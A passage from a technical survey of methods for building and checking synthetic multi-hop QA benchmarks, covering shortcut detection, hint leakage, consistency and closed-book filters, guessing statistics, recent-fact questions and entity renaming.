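A graph does let a program check for shortcuts, which is hard to do with plain text. The program looks for edges that connect non-adjacent nodes on the path and so let a solver skip a step. Khodadad and colleagues report such edges in 96 questions, or 9.9%. (That percentage is based on 971 questions, while the main text gives the size of the benchmark as 1,188.) The true share is probably higher, because a program can only find shortcuts that the extraction step turned into edges.

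*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) uses an existing graph, the hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles. Its benchmark, WebDetective, also reverses the usual order by starting with a finished single-hop question, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", about an Australian footballer. The answer, Graham Cornes, is one link from Kane's page. The pipeline deletes that link and finds the shortest remaining route with a breadth-first search, which examines all pages one link from the start, then all pages two links away, and so on until it reaches the answer. The new route goes from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother, Nicole Cornes, and then to her husband, Graham. The sentence that contains each link becomes a piece of gold evidence.

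Most paths through Wikipedia's links are irrelevant to the question. For example, a path may connect a father and his child through a university they both attended, but a reader couldn't infer their relationship from that. A question is therefore kept only if Qwen3-235B, a strong model, fails to answer it without evidence, answers it correctly with all the evidence, and fails when any one piece is removed. Reviewers still rejected more than half of the questions that passed this test, often because the evidence had gaps or was irrelevant.

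In the Cornes example, the three sentences make the answer probable but don't strictly establish it. The stepmother's husband is very likely the father of both brothers, but half-brothers can have different fathers. A chain assembled from Wikidata triples avoids this problem because the question asks for exactly what the triples state. In WebDetective, the question comes first, and the evidence has to support an answer by inference.

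The question also needs three hops only in WebDetective's altered copy of Wikipedia, because Kane's article on the real site gives the answer directly. In the notation of the previous section, WebDetective made the question valid by changing the collection D without changing q.

### Hints in the wording

WebDetective's unusual design responds to a problem with the other methods. When a model writes a question from a reasoning path, the wording tends to reveal the path. *Demystifying Deep Search* distinguishes two kinds of hint. A path hint spells out the steps, as in "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" A specification hint lists attributes that only the answer has, as in a question about a radio presenter and former footballer who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007. The solver can look for someone who fits the description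 without working out which connections matter.

By this standard the footbridge question contains a path hint, since "the designer of the Halden footbridge" reveals that the first step is to find the designer. Nearly all bridge questions contain such a hint, and HopWeaver's instructions call for a question that follows the path of the sub-questions. These questions are still valid under the four conditions, because the solver has to find both facts and connect them. But they test whether a model can carry out a given sequence of steps, so a builder who wants to test whether it can plan a search needs a different kind of question.

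Specification hints can do more damage. Suppose document B also says that Moe studied in Trondheim, and the teacher writes "Where was the Trondheim-educated designer of the Halden footbridge born?" Because the extra detail appears in document B, a search can find that document without document A. If no other text mentions a designer who studied in Trondheim, document B is enough to answer the question.

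HopWeaver's example three-hop question has this weakness. Its path starts with the violinist Didier Lockwood, who recorded a tribute to Stéphane Grappelli, then moves to the quintet Grappelli co-founded, and then to La Grosse Pomme, a nightclub where the quintet played in 1937. But the question also mentions Montmartre, a jazz quintet and the year 1937. A solver could search for those three details and reach the last document without finding out whom Lockwood honored.

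Such details are often there for a good reason. Khodadad and colleagues instruct the model to add descriptions when a one-hop question could have several answers. One of their published questions links carbon dioxide to formic acid, which chemists can make from it. It then links formic acid to carbonylation, a type of reaction that can use formic acid in place of toxic carbon monoxide gas. The question describes formic acid as the simplest carboxylic acid, so a chemist can identify it without the fact about carbon dioxide. The question also describes what carbonylation produces, and the passage on carbonylation contains most of that description.

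Uniqueness and minimality therefore conflict. Each added detail rules out rival answers, but it also gives the solver another way to reach the answer. The chemistry questions average 319 characters, and WebDetective's average 71. Details about the start of the path are safer than details about the end. For example, "the designer of the 1987 Halden footbridge" distinguishes between two footbridges without revealing anything about Moe.

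WebDetective largely avoids hints because its questions exist before the pipeline finds a path, so their wording can't describe that path. Reviewers also rejected questions that mentioned attributes of an intermediate entity. The builders masked the names of intermediate entities in the test copy of Wikipedia, so a solver can discover each one only by visiting the page before it on the path.

Masking leaves some questions with more than one route to the answer. One question asks which compilation album contains a song by the band Belle and Sebastian. The intended route goes from a novel with a similar title to the single on which the song first appeared, and then to the album. A solver can also go from the novel to the band's own page and find the album in its discography. *Demystifying Deep Search* accepts this route as legitimate and has a model judge whether the pages a solver visited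 support the answer. This is fair to the solver, but the listed evidence is only one of several sets that would support the answer.

Fusing sub-questions causes a different kind of error, which is easiest to see in a dataset built without source documents. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing question-and-answer pairs and has models write a new question about each answer. One chain asks for the year Vladimir Putin first became president of Russia (2000), then the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, and then the year the winner died. The model's fused version simply asked all three questions in a row.

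It was also ambiguous, because three people shared the prize in 2000. Annotators turned it into a single question and specified that the scientist was Russian, which leaves only Zhores Alferov. This detail is well placed because it singles out one of the three laureates without identifying him to someone who hasn't found the year.

### What each route leaves open

Long chains are hard to build by any method. You et al. started with 1,000 seed questions each for three-hop and six-hop chains. Their models produced 521 three-hop questions but only 194 six-hop ones, and annotators kept 480 and 166, respectively. A builder who needs long chains therefore has to generate many more candidates.

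HopWeaver's sub-questions are the best protection against faults within a chain. Each has its own answer and document, so a person or a verifier can check it separately. If the second document is about another Ingrid Moe, for example, comparing the two halves reveals the mismatch. A graph offers the same advantage only if its nodes are right. If the extraction step merges two people with the same name into one node, the paths through that node are false, and the program that samples paths cannot detect the error.

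TRIAD has no sub-questions to check, but its similarity search also helps find the passages most likely to contain the answer or a rival to it, since these are the ones most like the gold evidence. After a question has passed its checks, TRIAD retrieves more of these passages and asks a model whether each one supports the answer. It uses the results to label evidence and estimate difficulty. The paper doesn't describe rerunning the single-chunk check on the new passages, although one of them might answer the question by itself.

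None of the three routes deals fully with facts that appear in several places. *RARE* measured how often this happens in four collections of three to four thousand passages each. The share of facts that also appeared in a different passage was 1.4% in the Wikipedia sample, 25.1% in US legal code, 49.7% in patents and 63.2% in companies' financial filings. If facts repeat independently of one another, the two facts in a two-hop question would each appear in only one passage about 97% of the time for the Wikipedia sample and 14% of the time for the financial filings.

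HopWeaver's rule that each fact must appear in exactly one document nearly holds for the Wikipedia sample but usually fails for the filings, which are more like the private collections that many builders want to test. A question that relies on a repeated fact can still be valid, but its list of gold evidence is incomplete, so a RAG system that finds the other copy loses credit for a correct result.

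*RARE* splits each passage into single facts before generating any questions. For each candidate fact, it searches the other passages for similar facts and asks a model whether they are equivalent. It counts every passage with an equivalent fact as gold evidence for that hop. This search requires extra model calls, but without it, a benchmark builder who deletes the gold passage to test whether a question needs it may leave the same fact elsewhere in the collection.

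## Testing with the source supplied

If a question is sound, a capable solver with the gold evidence should reach the reference answer. In an answer-consistency check, the builder gives a solver the question and the gold evidence but not the reference answer, and keeps the question if the two answers match. For the footbridge question, the solver receives documents A and B and should answer "Tromsø". If the teacher had mistakenly recorded "Trondheim", the answers would differ and the question would fail the check.

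Giving the solver the source documents mainly tests whether they contain enough information to answer the question. The test can't detect a competing answer elsewhere in the collection, because the solver doesn't have access to the rest of it. Even when the solver's answer matches the expected one, it may have needed only one of the documents, or neither.

### Round-trip consistency

The idea predates language models that can write a whole benchmark. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) used it to clean up training data. One model picks a short answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a text about baseball's first World Series. A second writes a question to fit that answer, "when did the red sox first go to the world series". A third receives the passage and the question and picks an answer. If it also picks "1903", the question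 is roundtrip consistent and the pipeline keeps it.

The filter kept 30% of the questions from one set of models and 40% from another. Alberti and colleagues then checked 90 questions by hand. Of the 46 that had passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. If these small samples are representative, the filter rejected roughly 38% to 49% of the correct questions and accepted 24% to 33% of the incorrect ones. Models trained on the filtered questions still did better than models trained on unfiltered ones, but the same error rates would make a benchmark unusable, because most of its questions would be faulty.

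Today's teacher models make far fewer mistakes than the small models of 2019, so the percentages don't apply to them. But a consistency check can still pass a faulty question or reject a good one.

### Who should answer

A single general language model can do every step of the round trip. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 writes a question and answer from a passage, then answers the question again from the passage without being shown the first answer. The pipeline keeps the pair if the two answers match. Like any self-check, this catches mistakes that GPT-4 makes only once, but not those it repeats.

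A second model can share the mistake too. Suppose the documents concern a famous architect, and both the teacher and the solver learned a wrong birthplace in training. The teacher records it as the reference answer even though the document says otherwise, the solver gives the same answer, and the question passes. The effect depends on how often this happens. In a hypothetical set, 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and the solver matches 90% of the right ones. If it also reproduces 5% of the wrong ones, only 0.6% of the accepted questions have a wrong answer. If it reproduces 60% of them, the figure is about 7%, not much better than the 10% before filtering.

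Adding solvers helps only as far as their errors differ, and, as an earlier section explained, the errors of different models overlap. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) replaced the single solver with six versions of one model, trained from different random seeds. This reduces the effect of random variation in training, but the six versions share an architecture, so they probably still make many of the same errors.

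*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) varies the documents and keeps the model the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a training question and answers it from the gold documents. It then answers again from 40 documents returned by a keyword search, and the pipeline keeps the question if the two answers share enough words. The 40 documents may contain a rival answer, so this check gives some evidence about whether the answer is unique, which the plain version doesn't. However, Gemini can give the same answer both times from memory. The check may also reject good bridge questions, because a single keyword search can miss a document like B that a solver searching step by step would find once it had Moe's name.

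Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate set of checks. They screen tasks used to train Beam, an open-weight model, but the same faults occur in benchmarks. For mathematics and science, one filter accepts a question only if several solvers independently reach the same answer. For web-search questions, Reflection runs a model several times on each question and collects any recurring alternative to the reference answer. A judge then compares the two. If the judge prefers the alternative, the reference is probably wrong. If both answers satisfy the question, it is ambiguous, as the footbridge question would be if there were a second designer from Bergen. If neither does, the question contradicts itself. Reflection drops the question in all three cases.

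This gives the builder more information than a simple mismatch, because it suggests what is wrong. But it works only if some solver repeatedly gives a different answer. If every run repeats the teacher's mistake, the judge has no other answer to compare with it.

Reflection also gives a rare figure for what a second model family can add. Its pipeline for office tasks, such as preparing a report from several files, used one model family to write the tasks and to judge them during writing. A model from another family then voted three times on each task the first family had accepted, looking for five kinds of defect, and only about 42% survived. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, and these tasks are more complicated than a two-hop question.

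### Seven models and 83 novels

Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the 4,000 questions in *NOVELHOPQA*, of one to four hops each, from 83 public-domain novels. GPT-4o wrote a question about one paragraph, then rewrote it each time the pipeline added another paragraph. As a consistency check, seven models, including GPT-4o, answered the questions from the paragraphs used to write them, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Average scores ranged from 90.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 96.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

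These scores are good evidence that the passages support most of the reference answers. GPT-4o, which wrote the answers, scored 95.3%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. If many of those answers were mistakes that only GPT-4o makes, it should have had an advantage over the other models. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that all seven models make.

The scores are much weaker evidence of how many hops the questions need. The panel averaged 94.2% on one-hop questions and 93.2% on four-hop questions. If each hop were as hard as a one-hop question and the errors were independent, the four-hop average would be about 79%. The later hops may be easy when the solver has only four paragraphs to read, or many of the questions may not need four connected steps. One published question mentions a swollen river, silent frogs, sputtering lanterns and spinning compasses, then asks which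 four omens the villagers cited. The reference answer is the same four things. The question contains its own answer, and testing with the passages supplied can't reveal this fault.

Gupta and colleagues state that they discarded every question that at least one of the seven models missed, but their counts don't fit this rule. They removed 37 of the 1,000 one-hop questions and 42 of the 1,000 four-hop ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite alone missed about 91 and 104. The stated rule would have removed between 10% and 48% of the four-hop questions, depending on how much the models' misses overlapped. They must have applied a looser filter, so the final set must still contain questions that some of the models got wrong.

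### Hard questions and broken ones

A solver's answer may differ from the reference answer because the reference is wrong, the question is ambiguous, the evidence is incomplete, or the solver made a mistake. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), which rejects a question if a verifier can't recover the answer from the gold documents, lists only the first three causes. A rule that drops every question with a mismatch also ignores the possibility of solver error, so it removes valid questions that are merely difficult.

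An early paper, *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020), points out that questions the filtering model finds difficult may be of high quality. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* makes the same point, and got its best results by combining a different filter with self-training, in which models supply new answers. That can work for training data, but in a benchmark it would replace the teacher's answers with the solvers'.

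The loss depends heavily on how many solvers must match the reference answer. The table shows a hypothetical panel of seven solvers with independent errors. Each solver matches the reference on 99% of easy valid questions, 70% of hard valid questions, and 10% of questions whose reference answer is wrong.

| Rule for keeping a question | Easy valid questions kept | Hard valid questions kept | Wrong references kept |
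|---|---|---|---|
| All seven match | 93% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| At least four match | Nearly 100% | 87% | 0.3% |
| At least one matches | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 52% |

Requiring all seven to match removes hardly any more wrong references than a majority rule does, but it removes most of the hard questions. Shared errors would make the majority rule look worse than it does here, but the stricter rule would still remove those hard questions.

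A unanimous rule also limits the benchmark's difficulty to what the weakest panel model can do. Every panel model scored 100% on the remaining questions when given the gold evidence, so the set can't show that a newer model reads that evidence better. It can even put the newer model at a disadvantage, because the filter removes questions that any panel model misread but keeps those that only the newer model misreads.

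However, the cap applies to reading the evidence, while many benchmarks mainly test finding it. In the main NovelHopQA test, the model receives an excerpt of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) that contains the relevant paragraphs. No model reached 80% on four-hop questions at the longest length. The filter helps here because if a model could answer from the relevant paragraphs alone, its failure on the long excerpt is probably due to the extra text rather than a faulty question.

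The pipeline in *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) first sorts one-hop questions into three groups by testing whether a model can answer them with and without the source document. A question is "too simple" if the model answers correctly without the document, and "too hard" if the model fails even with it. If the model succeeds only with the document, the question is valid and can become part of a longer chain. The pipeline then tests each combined question in the same way, and also classes it as too simple if the model succeeds with only some of the documents.

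The default model is GPT-4o-mini, so "too hard" means too hard for a small model from 2024. The "too hard" group also includes every question whose reference answer is wrong, unless the model gave the same wrong answer, and the sorting doesn't separate these from questions that are actually hard. Three people later reviewed each of the generated questions. Reviewing the questions that passed can remove bad ones, but good questions that the model failed stay excluded.

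Some faulty questions can also pass as valid. One published example is a question about which theological perspective is associated with "the type of church established in Amherst, Victoria by the year 1857". According to the source, there was "also" a Wesleyan church by 1857. If the town had churches of other denominations by then, the question has several answers, but a solver that picks the Wesleyan one will match the reference answer.

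Even with this limit on difficulty, the finished benchmark is hard for models that have to search. GPT-5 exactly matched the reference answer on 22.6% of the four-hop chain questions, which GPT-4o-mini had answered when given the right documents. A more lenient model judge accepted 39.3% of GPT-5's answers.

The choice of filtering model affects which questions are kept, even when it has no influence on the reference answers. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a generator of questions that combine search with arithmetic, uses one model both to generate questions and to filter them by difficulty, but computes the reference answers with a program. Rerunning only the filter with another company's model kept 78.8% of the originally selected questions. For training data, *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommends a checker that is stronger than the model that will learn from the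 questions. By the same logic, a benchmark needs a checker at least as strong as the models it will test.

### Why GPT-4o missed half of HopWeaver's bridge questions

A builder can also keep the mismatches and try to explain them. Shen and colleagues gave four solvers the gold documents for 100 HopWeaver questions of each type. The table shows how often each solver's answer matched the reference exactly.

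| Solver | Bridge questions | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 62% |

Shen and colleagues examined all 49 bridge questions on which GPT-4o was marked wrong. In 18 cases the answer was correct but worded differently, for example a full name where the reference had only the surname. They attributed 29 of the other cases to faulty reasoning and 2 to incomplete evidence, and concluded that the low score was due to the difficulty of the task, not to poor questions.

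The first part of this is convincing. Exact matching is a poor measure here, and counting the 18 correct answers it marked wrong raises GPT-4o's score to 69%. Comparison questions are less affected because their answer is usually one of two names in the question, which the solver can copy.

The 29 reasoning errors are harder to accept without more evidence. None of the three categories covers a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question, so an answer that differs from a faulty reference could be counted as a reasoning error. In a separate check of 100 questions written by QwQ-32B, Shen and colleagues found faults in 8 reasoning paths, mostly gaps in the listed evidence.

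The table also fits their explanation badly. If weak reasoning caused most of the misses, stronger solvers should do much better. They do on comparison questions, where GPT-4o beats the small Qwen3-8B by 32 points, but on bridge questions the gap is 4 points, well within the sampling error for 100 questions. A problem that affects all four solvers about equally, such as strict matching or flawed questions, would produce this pattern. The questions may also divide into easy ones that every solver gets right and hard ones that they all miss.

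Reflection has a procedure that could help decide. For questions taken from science forums, a model tries each question several times, a judge grades the attempts, and a final step reviews them together with the reference answer. If several attempts give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If a rejected answer is defensible under another reading, the question is ambiguous. If the judge has graded equivalent answers differently, the grading is at fault. A question counts as difficult only if none of these problems is found. Solvers can also agree on a wrong answer, so a person should still read the documents in disputed cases before changing a reference.

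HopWeaver's sub-questions allow a more direct test. The builder can give GPT-4o document A with the first sub-question, then document B with the second. If it answers both correctly but fails the combined question, the problem is in linking the steps or in how the teacher merged the sub-questions. If it fails the second sub-question even with the right document, the builder should check the reference answer first, because finding a birthplace in a short passage is easy for GPT-4o. Running a current frontier model on the same 31 questions would also help, because a stronger solver should avoid most of the reasoning errors, but wrong reference answers would still produce mismatches.

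## Testing with the source withheld

A closed-book filter gives a solver only the question and removes the question if the reply matches the reference answer. It would drop the question about the birthplace of the Sydney Opera House's designer and keep the one about the footbridge.

The filter can let a question through even when a model can answer part of it without the documents. Suppose the question asks for the name of the first boat owned by the designer of the Sydney Opera House. A model may be able to name Jørn Utzon as the designer but not name the boat. It fails closed-book, so the question stays, but when given the documents it needs only the one about the boat. Trivedi and colleagues' test, described earlier, catches this because it checks each hop separately.

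### Solvers, attempts and guesses

The builder has to choose which solvers to use, how many attempts each gets, how many correct answers it takes to remove a question, and how to treat guesses. A stronger solver can answer more questions from memory, so more are removed. Extra attempts catch answers that a model recalls only some of the time, but they also give it more chances to guess correctly.

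The table shows how often each rule would remove a question if the solvers knew nothing about it and guessed independently at random.

| Rule for removing a question | Two possible answers | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only attempt is correct | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| At least two of three are correct | 50% | 16% | 7% |
| At least one of four is correct | 94% | 68% | 52% |
| At least five of eight are correct | 36% | 3% | 0.5% |

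Lucky guesses are much less likely when the answer is open-ended. A model that has never heard of Moe could name any town in Norway, so even the loosest rule would rarely remove the footbridge question because of a lucky guess. Answers such as a recent year or a large country are easier to guess.

*RECON* used the two-of-three rule. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried every question once, with instructions to abstain unless they were confident. On questions with six options and one right answer, the prompt also said that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 0.2 and an abstention would score zero. Random guessing therefore scores zero on average. Abstentions counted as not correct. The rule removed 190 of the benchmark's 1,604 questions, or 11.8%.

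The models can't have remembered those 190 answers, because a program invented the case files. Some were lucky guesses. If all three models had guessed at random on the 392 single-answer questions, the rule would have removed about 29. The models probably got others by common sense, since some questions ask for the order of events and a lab result can't come before the sample. For the rest, the wording or the options may have hinted at the answer. A closed-book filter is therefore useful even for invented documents.

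The instruction to abstain had a limited effect. GPT-5.1 abstained on 14.6% of the questions left after filtering and answered 4.1% fully correctly, so it gave wrong or incomplete answers to about four in five.

*RECON* calls the filter models' low closed-book scores on the kept questions a "downward-biased floor", because the filter kept the questions that these models had mostly failed. Suppose three models each get 30% of the questions right by guessing alone, and the filter discards every question that two or three of them got right. Each model will have been right on only 19% of the remaining questions, even though these are no harder to guess than the discarded ones. A fourth model that guesses equally well would still score 30% on them. The builder therefore has to test a model that wasn't used in the filter to find out how many of the kept questions can still be answered from memory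 or by guessing.

### Coin flips on comparison questions

Shen and colleagues used a question-only test to measure HopWeaver's questions and didn't remove any of them. The table gives the share of exact matches on 100 questions of each type.

| Solver | Bridge questions | Comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 50% |

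A comparison question usually names both candidates, as in "Was Liszt or Mosonyi born first?", so random guessing gets half of these right. This can make comparison questions look far easier to answer from memory than other questions. Three of the four solvers scored within three points of random guessing, so their scores are no evidence that they knew any of the answers.

GPT-4o's 69% is too high to be luck alone. If it knew some of the answers and guessed at random between the two names on the rest, it knew about 38 of the 100 and guessed another 31 correctly. A filter that dropped every question GPT-4o got right would then delete 38 remembered questions and 31 good ones. The 31 questions left would be no better than the 31 good ones deleted, because only luck separates them. The two-of-three rule has the same problem, since it removes half of all two-option questions whose answers nobody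 knows.

One remedy is to ask each comparison both ways, such as who was born first and who was born later. A solver that can recall the dates gets both right, while one that guesses at random does so only a quarter of the time. A solver that always picks the first name gets exactly one right in every pair, and this pattern reveals that it is guessing.

Guessing helps little on bridge questions, so GPT-4o's 29% probably comes mostly from memory, helped by descriptions that narrow down the answer. Exact matching probably understates the share here too. GPT-4o scores 40.5% on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

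Shen and colleagues point out that every solver did better with the gold documents, and take this as a sign that the questions need evidence. That is true of the set as a whole but not, at least for GPT-4o, of the 29 bridge questions it answered without evidence.

### A filter built with one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested whether a filter that works against one model also works against others. It used UA-JudgeExam, a set of 11,990 human-written multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. Unlike a closed-book filter, the test withholds the question itself and gives the model only the four options, so the model can only pick the one that sounds most like real law.

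A model can sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", the phrase in Ukraine's civil code, and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A model that knows the code can recognize the correct phrase from the options alone.

Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5 try each set of options eight times, in random order, and dropped the item if Haiku was right five or more times. Overall, Haiku was right 38.3% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The leak was concentrated in a minority of items. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, compared with an expected 0.2 items from random guessing. The filter kept 8,128 items.

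Haiku scored 20.4% on these items with the question hidden. This is below chance because the filter kept items on which the option Haiku tends to choose was wrong, which is the bias that *RECON* warns about. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items.

Most other models gained little from the options. Ovcharov established this by subtracting the score each model would get just from favoring certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered A on 92% of items, and A is correct for 29% of them, so its score of 29.2% is not evidence of a leak. After the correction, four of the eighteen models had a sizeable excess: GPT-5.6 (26.5 percentage points), Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0), GPT-5.4 (10.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.1). The other fourteen had an excess of 3.1 points or less.

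The filter also removed items that most models could often answer without seeing the question. Eleven of the twelve models that Ovcharov tested on the rejected items scored between 52% and 79% with the question hidden. The filter therefore protected the benchmark against most models, but it failed against some of the strongest, which are usually the ones a new benchmark is meant to separate.

These models could have memorized the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov checked by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. An examiner made up the wrong options, so legal knowledge alone would not supply their wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact text in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at picking the right answer on those items than on others. Recognizing plausible law therefore seems a better explanation than memorization, although Ovcharov had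 no equally strong model trained before the exam's publication for a conclusive comparison.

This evidence comes from one exam and one fairly small filtering model, and open-ended questions have no answer options that could give the answer away. But multi-hop questions have shown a similar decline. Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue in 2021 so that the models of the time could not answer its questions without the text. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) note in *SYNTHWORLDS* that Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26% on it without documents, using a measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

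Ovcharov advises builders to filter with several models from different companies and accept that fewer questions will remain. This narrows the gap between today's models, but it doesn't account for later models that know more facts. Builders therefore need to record the date of a closed-book filter and the models used, and repeat the filter when stronger models arrive.

### Facts too recent to remember

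Another approach is to write questions about events that no current model has seen. To measure the need for such questions, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) first tested six models without tools on four older, human-written benchmarks: BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart (web search), GAIA (general assistant tasks), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). The models answered between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, with an average of 38.9%.

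The four-attempt rule inflates these figures. Even so, a high score from memory is a fault in BrowseComp, which is meant to test web browsing, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of its questions without browsing. A high score from memory isn't a fault in Humanity's Last Exam, because expert knowledge is part of what that benchmark tests.

The new benchmark has 335 questions, also written by people. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and lists of software vulnerabilities. The builders excluded widely reported events because models can learn about them quickly through later training. Reviewers then tried to replace the recent pages with older ones, and discarded a question if they could replace every recent page.

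Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the models probably scored lower because they could no longer rely on memorized information.

Including a recent fact in a question doesn't guarantee that the solver has to use it. One published example asks for a software product with a newly reported vulnerability, but it also describes the product's name and its Canadian developer. A model trained on text about the company might identify the product without the report. Any protection that a recent fact gives against answering from memory is also temporary, as it was for Tang and Yang's news articles.

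*LiveBrowseComp* also tested what happens when a model can search but can't find the evidence. It used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents and removed every document that supported the answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. All six models scored lower with this search than with no tools, even though they could still draw on memory. Their average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

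The paper's explanation is that search agents tend to guess an answer from memory, look for confirmation, and give up even a correct guess when they find none. Consistent with this, more than half of the agents' search queries started from their own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. A more charitable reading is that a model with search tools should distrust an answer that no document supports, and that the misleading documents predictably misled the agents.

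Under either reading, this setup can't replace a closed-book test, because a model that fails after a fruitless search might have answered correctly without searching.

### What deletion does to the rest of the benchmark

A closed-book filter, which removes questions a model can answer without the source, tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model working from memory will seldom give the same wrong answer. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 draft questions, 100 have wrong reference answers, and the model correctly answers 300 of the other 900 from memory. Removing those 300 leaves 700 questions and raises the share with wrong reference answers from 10% to 14%.

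One example is *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), a benchmark of 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, most of which language models wrote from sourced facts. Before the final release, Khudov examined the 97 questions that all sixteen tested model configurations got wrong. Of these, 54 were defective, with faults such as a wrong answer key or duplicate options, and another 9 were doubtful enough to drop. Only the remaining 34 were simply hard. Builders should therefore check the reference answers with the documents supplied, whatever the result of the closed-book filter.

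Khudov also doubts whether a panel of models can judge which questions are answerable without the source. On a sample of 50 questions, a panel of three models rated about 83% as solvable from general knowledge, while the human reviewer solved about 12%. Agreement between the two was close to chance. Khudov concluded that the models overstate how many questions can be answered without the source, and labeled the 1,601 questions the panel had flagged instead of deleting them. Deleting them would have removed nearly half the benchmark and left the questions whose answers the panel happened not to know.

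The comparison with people has to be read with care. Random guessing on four options gives 25%, so a reviewer who solved 12% must have been counting only the answers they knew. The sample also deliberately included questions that other checks had flagged as suspect. The paper describes the panel's task both as solving the questions and as judging whether world knowledge would be enough to solve them. People are prone to overconfidence when they judge this, so a filter should compare actual answers with the reference answer.

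More importantly, the benchmark is for models, which can answer more questions about wine than most people can. The models in this evaluation appear to have been given only the questions. The sixteen configurations scored on average 32.6 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, so the flags do track what models can answer without the source. The best model still got about 70% of the unflagged questions right, so too few questions may be flagged. The human result shows that these questions aren't common knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that a model needs the source to answer them.

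Labeling does have an advantage over deletion, because anyone can report the two groups separately and redo the labels when new models come out.

Deleting questions might also distort the ranking of the models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied filters that drop a question when too many models on a panel answer it correctly. One of these filters, used to make MMLU-Pro from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, removed questions that more than half of eight models could answer. Because MMLU has no source documents, this rule works like a closed-book filter.

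Taking part in such a filter lowers a model's score. Its vote matters only when the other votes leave a question on the borderline. The filter then removes the question if the model answered it correctly and keeps it if the model got it wrong, so the vote can never raise a score computed from the same answers. In Li's simulations on MMLU, taking part lowered a panel member's score by 6.5 points when the panel had eight members and by 1.0 when it had 64.

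Whether this changes the order of the models depends on which models are compared. Li compared five of the eight filter models and 70 unrelated systems on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro retained. Of 2,775 pairs, 261 changed order, against 16 to 39 for random selections of the same number of questions. But most of these reversals involved weak systems that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, where small differences mean little. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in a random selection. No reversal among all 75 systems was statistically significant.

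That changed when Li added 79 systems descended from the filter models. There were now 36 established reversals, and in every one the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, whose family had four of the filter panel's eight votes. MMLU-Pro's builders also reviewed the questions after filtering, so the panel may not have caused all of the reversals.

The evidence so far suggests that a filter of this kind does not change the ranking of reasonably strong models unrelated to the filter models, but can put related models at a disadvantage. Li recommends reporting those related models separately. *RECON* includes its three filter models in its main results, but they are given the case file there, so the size of any penalty is unknown.

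### Renaming a whole collection

SynthWorlds, by Gu and colleagues, renames people and places throughout a collection of documents so that memorized facts don't help a model answer. This avoids deleting questions that a model could otherwise answer without the source. Other benchmark builders rename people and places only within a single question and its evidence.

The pipeline samples a connected set of facts from Wikidata and gives every named entity an invented name of the same type. Names that derive from one another have to stay linked. Vancouver is named after George Vancouver, so if the city becomes Metronis, the explorer becomes Altheon Metronis. The pipeline also changes the dates. A language model then writes documents from the renamed facts, and the pipeline swaps the real names back in to produce a second collection. Both collections have the same 6,290 documents, with the same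 sentences and the same links between them.

The questions also come in matching pairs. For example, one question asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the other asks the same about Derek Veylan. The 1,200 pairs are built by chaining single-hop questions, as in MuSiQue.

Gu and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores on the two versions its knowledge advantage. They tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without the documents, both models scored about 20 out of 100 with the real names and close to zero with the invented ones, so the renaming almost entirely prevented them from answering from memory. It also didn't make the questions harder to reason about, since both models did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones when they received the gold documents among a few distractors.

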